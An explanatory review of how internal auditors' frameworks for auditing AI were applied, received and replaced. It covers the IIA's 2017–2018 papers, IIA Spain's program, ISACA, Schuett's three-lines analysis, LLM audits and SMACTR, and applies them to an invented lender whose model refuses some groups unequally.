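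Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured some of these problems on a model that predicts loan defaults, using a public set of 32,581 applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top-ranked inputs, but the model had only 17 inputs, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about six. The two methods did not reliably agree on the order of importance, as their rank correlation of 0.43 was not statistically significant. An auditor who asked for the main reason behind the lender's decisions might get a different answer from each method.

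Pratama and Tseng then gave the leading factors in individual cases to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and had it write a short rationale. In one case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. This single failure does not show how often a stronger model would make the same mistake, but it does expose a weakness in the IIA's interview, because a manager who read that rationale aloud would have sounded well informed. The auditor should compare a sample of written reasons with the attributions behind them, then change the inputs to see whether the score moves as the explanation implies.

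### Performance

The performance table begins with working sessions in which auditors explain to the people who set AI metrics what makes information "sufficient, reliable, relevant, and useful". The Standards apply the same four words to the evidence that auditors collect. At the invented lender, an auditor might point out that the default rate is reliable and relevant but not sufficient, because it excludes refused applicants, and suggest also reporting approval rates by group. Those rates could reveal the problem that the bias procedure missed.

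The next procedure is to apply the banking industry's stress-testing techniques to see how AI would perform in extreme scenarios. Of the procedures in the three papers, this comes closest to having the auditor run test cases through a system, though the IIA names no technique or scenario. The lender's auditor could cut every applicant's income by a fifth, run the applications again and see how many the model still approves, then estimate how many existing borrowers would default in such a downturn. The auditor would learn whether meeting the 5% target depends on good economic conditions, but would not see the unequal refusals without separating the results by group.

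For communicating results, the procedure merely repeats the objective and lists seven Standards on reporting.

The last objective is the broadest because it covers assurance over both the first line's controls and the second line's oversight of AI. Its entire procedure is to "embrace robotics and other forms of AI" when performing the audit. The IIA says that using AI is perhaps the best way for internal audit to show its competence in the subject. That may be so, but the procedure doesn't specify what to test. Software could help an auditor examine all 715 loans instead of a sample, after the auditor had decided which control to examine and what would count as a failure. A usable procedure would be to check whether lending managers reviewed the default rate every month and whether the compliance team approved each change to the cut-off. An auditor who used AI for this work would also have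 to be able to explain its results.

### IIA Spain's work program

The IIA's Spanish affiliate later produced a program with more specific procedures, *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, which the IIA posted in English in February 2025. It keeps the six headings of Part I's version of the framework, adds measurements under them and, in places, has auditors repeat the organisation's tests.

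Some of IIA Spain's additions fill gaps in Part III. Instead of "meaning making", it expects a documented procedure for interpreting results, with tolerance margins and actions to take when results fall outside them. It also extends the bias objective to intentional bias and adds a review of whether anyone is using the results illegally or against company policy.

The table applies its main tests to the invented lender.

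| Test | What it would show | Would it reveal the unequal refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | That the model exists and has up-to-date documentation | No |
| Back testing, with a past run repeated by the auditor | Whether the model's past results can be reproduced from historical data | No |
| Stress testing, also repeated by the auditor | How the model responds to unusual inputs | No |
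| Hallucination rate | Nothing, unless generative AI writes the refusal letters | No |
| Sensitivity analysis | How far changes in an input, such as postcode, alter the score | Possibly, if that input stands in for group membership |
| False positive and false negative rates | The share of good applicants refused and of bad risks approved | Only if the lender knows the outcomes and the overall rate looks too high |
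| Bias monitoring | Whether the lender looks for bias and corrects it | Yes, if the lender compares the groups |

For a model that predicts default, a false positive is a creditworthy applicant the model refuses. The invented lender's overall false positive rate is 15%, or 120 of 800. IIA Spain expects organisations to set values for these rates in advance. If the lender had set a limit of 10%, someone reviewing the breach would look at the 120 refusals and find that 100 came from group B. With a limit of 20%, the model would pass, because IIA Spain does not ask for error rates by group. In practice, the lender could not calculate the rate without something like the random sample of approvals described above.

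IIA Spain also repeats the 2018 bias test almost unchanged. The auditor compares results with objectives, identifies deviations and determines whether algorithmic bias caused them, so the lender again passes at 4.9%. This is surprising because IIA Spain's own example of bias is a credit model that might suggest fewer loans to women after learning from historical data in which women had defaulted more often.

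Bias monitoring is the test most likely to catch the problem. IIA Spain expects organisations to evaluate their models continually for ethnic, racial, gender and other biases, and auditors to obtain the history of those reviews. If the lender had compared approval rates, its records would show the 80% and 63% figures, and the auditor could ask what the lender did about them. If the lender had never made the comparison, the auditor could report the missing control without proving that the model was biased.

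## How the framework was received and replaced

Internal auditors mostly treated the IIA's framework as a starting point, and some kept using parts of it after the IIA replaced it. AI governance researchers found it less useful.

### Auditors' reactions

In October 2019 the trade site Corporate Compliance Insights published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the available guidance by Kevin Alvero and Randy Pierson, internal auditors at the audience-measurement company Nielsen. They wrote that no definitive framework for auditing AI existed yet and that audit functions could use the IIA's sample procedures as a starting point. Alvero sat on the board of an IIA chapter in Florida, so he was not fully independent of the institute. The article describes the three-component version but credits it to Part I, which has six components and no procedures.

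Alvero and Pierson also drew up their own list of subjects that any AI audit should cover. Much of the list, including governance, strategy and cyber resilience, follows the IIA. They gave outside suppliers a separate heading, whereas the IIA's tables have no procedure for assessing them. They suggested that a supplier's own performance figures might no longer be enough, and wanted organisations to show that AI was a better option than other tools.

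They proposed asking whether an algorithm is biased in a way that conflicts with the company's mission, ethics or values. An auditor can answer that more easily than the IIA's question of whether outcomes are free from unintended bias, provided the company has written down its values in enough detail to audit against.

*Auditing artificial intelligence*, a guide from Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, lists five frameworks. It puts the IIA's first, without explaining the order, and uses the six headings from Part I. The other four come from the IT association ISACA, the US Government Accountability Office, and the data protection authorities of Singapore and the UK. Chartered IIA last reviewed the guide in February 2024, about two months after the IIA released a replacement framework, but the guide doesn't mention the replacement and describes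 the EU's AI Act as it stood in December 2022. The review was probably light, and the old listing may be an oversight.

### ISACA's approach

ISACA, whose members audit and govern IT, published *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. It applied COBIT 2019, ISACA's existing framework for governing IT, to AI. COBIT divides the work into objectives and each objective into numbered practices. Alvero and Pierson called ISACA's guidance "more granular and technical" than the IIA's.

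Chartered IIA prints a selection of COBIT practices. Under those for strategy, an organisation should define the digital capabilities it wants, analyse the gap between those and what it has, and then write a plan. The IIA's strategy table has no gap analysis, so an auditor using COBIT has one more document to ask for. The two approaches are nearly the same on audit trails. Chartered IIA suggests using a COBIT practice on traceability to check that the trail explains the rationale behind every AI decision. For an opaque model, this is as hard to achieve as the IIA's own objective.

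ISACA also listed nine challenges in auditing AI, with solutions. It advised auditors who lack explicit guidance to "focus on controls and governance, not algorithms". Hans Nieuwlands, then chief executive of IIA Nederland, took nearly the opposite view in a remark that the IIA printed in Part II. He wrote that audits needed "specifically to address the logic used in the design of the algorithms".

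ISACA's advice suits an audit function that has no data scientists. At the invented lender whose model refused one in four creditworthy applicants in group B, an auditor checking controls could report that nobody had compared the two groups. But an auditor who didn't think to look for that comparison would pass the model. The Chartered IIA doesn't follow the advice strictly either, because it suggests auditing business-critical algorithms, even ones that don't use AI, to build confidence.

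### The copies on NIST's website

All three IIA papers are on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as attachments to a public comment, which does not mean NIST endorsed them. Moore (2020), an IT business analyst at the US Agency for Global Media, emailed them to NIST on 21 August 2020 in response to a draft paper on explainable AI. NIST had promised to publish every comment unedited. NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists Moore's comment under 2 September, with seven attachments.

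The email is also evidence that somebody used the papers. Moore's office was developing an AI governance program for the agency. It had studied proposed US legislation, technical standards, Canada's algorithmic impact assessments and material from the audit profession, and drew seven principles from them. Those on oversight, data management, misuse and cybersecurity overlap with the IIA's framework. Two others, on human rights and on a documented chain of command that leads back to a human, have no counterpart among the IIA's headings. Moore doesn't say which source each principle came from, so it is unclear how much the IIA contributed. The office was also writing rules for governing AI rather than auditing it.

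### Researchers and the three lines

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) asked how companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI could adopt the three lines of defense model. He wrote that the IIA's papers refer to the model but that it "does not play a key role" in them. He also concluded that the few existing proposals were not detailed enough to give meaningful guidance.

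Schuett somewhat understates the role of the three lines of defense model. Part II gives each line a role in AI and recommends the model for assessing governance, and the last objective in Part III covers the controls of the first line and the oversight of the second. But he is right about the lack of detail. The IIA describes the first line's job in one sentence: operational managers should own and manage AI risks from day to day. Schuett identifies who those managers would be, from the research lead on a single project up to the chief technology or scientific officer. He also suggests steps they could take, such as searching databases of past incidents, adopting a policy on publishing potentially harmful research, or restricting access to an AI model.

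The IIA and Schuett were writing for different readers. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organisation followed the three lines model. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives (CAEs) in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had implemented it. Most of the IIA's readers therefore already had three lines and mainly needed to know where AI fitted in. As far as Schuett could tell from public documents, big technology companies and AI labs had not adopted the model and would have to set it up first. He was also mainly concerned with harm to people and society, whereas the IIA focuses on value to the organisation.

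Schuett's review found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, a weakness that the IIA's framework shares. The evidence for internal audit on its own is a little better. In a survey of 37 CAEs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceived risk may differ from actual risk. Critics of the model also argue that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. An auditor who reviews the second line's AI policies, as Part II recommends, could easily miss both problems.

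Some AI governance researchers did want more internal auditing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Schuett worked, commented on the first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It recommended that organisations set up an internal audit function to continually assess whether using NIST's framework had made them better at managing AI risks.

### Large language models

The IIA wrote its framework for an organisation that examines its own AI. Large language models made that examination harder, because one company typically trains the model and others adapt it for their products. In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose audits at three levels: the governance of the company that develops the model, the model after its initial training and before release, and each application built on it. The results of each audit inform the others.

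If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, its internal auditors can examine the chatbot and the bank's governance of it, and much of the IIA's framework would help them. They can't audit the model before its release, so they depend on the developer to do that and share the results. Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should carry out the audits, while the IIA assigns the bank's share of the work to its internal auditors.

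### Auditing one system at a time

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them at Google, set out an internal audit method that follows a single AI system from the first proposal to the decision whether to launch it. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages:

1. Scoping: review the intended use and its likely social impact.
2. Mapping: find out who is involved and begin listing how the system could fail.
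3. Artifact collection: gather the documents on the data and the model.
4. Testing: try to make the system fail.
5. Reflection: compare the results with the company's declared ethical principles and plan repairs.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" works through two invented projects. One is a photo booth whose camera fires when it detects a smile. Mapping reveals that the detector may exclude people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and testing finds that it performs worse for some underrepresented groups. The company could retrain it on more diverse data. The other project is a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm might separate a family and a missed case might lead to a child's death, so the company may decide to cancel the project.

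The testing stage adds what the IIA's tables most lack, which is a way to run cases through a system. Only the stress test in Part III comes close. At the invented lender, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in details associated with group B, such as a postcode, and compare the scores. If those details caused the unequal refusals, the test would probably show it.

This closeness to the product reduces auditors' independence somewhat. Auditors using SMACTR may write missing documents themselves, and they draw up the repair plan jointly with the engineers. Under the IIA's rules, they would have trouble auditing the same system again. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. They don't cover how to choose which systems to audit, which is the IIA's first step, so an audit function could sensibly use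 the IIA's risk assessment to pick a system and SMACTR to test it. It would still have to set its own pass marks, because Raji and colleagues leave open how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be.

They cite the IIA's Standard 2300, on performing an engagement, from a 2007 edition of its professional rules, but not its AI framework, which was about two years old by then. One omission proves little, but the researchers were writing about internal audits of AI and had already looked to the IIA for guidance.

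### The IIA's own verdict

In August 2023 the IIA reviewed the framework in a brief, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, and judged it "largely relevant and useful in most internal audit areas". The brief relies on one expert, Eric Wilson, the chief audit executive of Gulfport Energy, who considered the framework ahead of its time. Wilson belonged to the IIA committee whose members vet the briefs' topics, so the review was close to a self-assessment.

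The brief restates only the six-component version and leaves out the tables of objectives and procedures. The IIA thus reaffirmed the outline without checking whether the procedures still worked. It also did not identify the areas where the framework was no longer relevant, although "largely" and "most" imply that there were some. The IIA even credited the framework with anticipating generative AI, based on the framework's misleading passage about opacity in machines that learn on their own or communicate with each other.

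Wilson gives a more useful example from a former employer, where he helped build a system that combined data science, software robots and AI. The company wrote separate controls for each part, then realised that it also needed controls over the whole system, including limits on how far the AI could alter the other parts. No procedure in the IIA's tables covers such limits. The brief also adds risks missing from the 2017 list, such as copyright infringement in AI-generated content and data poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data.

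According to Wilson, many organisations had left AI on their risk profiles without acting on it because they lacked understanding or expertise. If so, the IIA's advice to include AI in the risk assessment had been much easier to follow than its advice to audit it. The brief's survey figures can't confirm this because they measure perceived risk, not audits of AI. Of 562 North American audit leaders surveyed in late 2022, 78% rated cybersecurity a high or very high risk and 57% said the same of IT.

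### The replacement

The IIA released an updated framework about four months later. The IIA's December 2023 announcement, *IIA Launches an AI Knowledge Center*, presents it as one of three new tools. Other pages about the framework have later dates. IIA Nederland published *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* on 4 January 2024, and the IIA's current page for the framework is dated 13 September 2024 and calls it the 2024 framework.

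The September page may describe a revised text, because it mentions the Global Internal Audit Standards, which the IIA published on 9 January 2024, after the December release. But the IIA could have referred to the Standards before publishing them, and the page doesn't mention any changes since December. The replacement therefore dates from December 2023, regardless of how the current edition is labelled.

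The new framework has four parts. It opens with an overview of AI, its history and its uses in organisations, and includes a checklist for practitioners. The central material covers governance, management and internal audit. The IIA arranged the 2017 framework mainly by subject, such as data quality or the black box, but arranges the new one by who is responsible. Weaver's *AI Is Here*, a 2025 consultancy guide, describes the new framework as built around the Three Lines Model, the IIA's revision of the three lines of defense, which Schuett had found marginal in the old papers.

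The IIA lists expanded coverage of generative AI and large language models among the changes. According to Weaver, the framework also suits companies that use AI only in software they buy, whereas in 2017 the IIA wanted organisations to have a working big data strategy before they considered AI.

The emphasis on reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, improves on the 2018 objective of outcomes free from unintended bias. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the invented lender compares approval rates between groups and investigates large gaps. The auditor still has to judge how much testing is enough, because the term doesn't specify it.

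The checklist is a quick way to begin assessing how an organisation approaches, uses, manages and reports on AI, and the IIA tells auditors to adapt it. Raji and colleagues had warned that people may fill in checklists blindly, and recommended avoiding yes/no questions and asking engineers to describe how they assess ethical risk. Weaver similarly prefers written findings to pass or fail marks. It advises auditors to first list each AI system with the process it supports, the type of decision it makes and its owner, and then to try a small audit of a low-risk system such as a chatbot. Weaver sells this kind of help, but making the list is a sensible first step for anyone.

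The three older papers are free to read, but the IIA's *Demystifying AI* (2024) lists the new framework as available only to members. Non-members can't easily compare the new procedures with the old ones, and the old papers are still easier to borrow from.

### After the replacement

Parts of the first framework stayed in circulation. IIA Spain's work program, which the IIA posted in English in 2025, keeps the six headings. *Auditing AI* (McDowell, 2025), a set of training slides for accountants in North Carolina, repeats almost word for word a sentence from Part I telling internal auditors to pay attention to practical uses of AI in business and to develop the necessary competencies. Neither document shows that anyone still used the 2017–2018 procedures in audits.

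The IIA has since added to the new framework. *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance*, also from the IIA, discusses agentic AI, which can make decisions and use other systems and tools, and still refers auditors to the framework for best practices and controls. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), a notice from 25 August, announces a collection of ready-made AI prompts for audit work and a recent set of support tools for the framework. It does not announce a new edition.

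The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* consist of four questionnaires, also for members only. Two help internal auditors examine the board's oversight of AI and management's handling of AI risks. The third helps an organisation's risk management function assess how well management handles those risks. The fourth helps the board's audit committee check whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately. The 2017–2018 tables had no equivalent, because every procedure in them was for the auditors to carry out.
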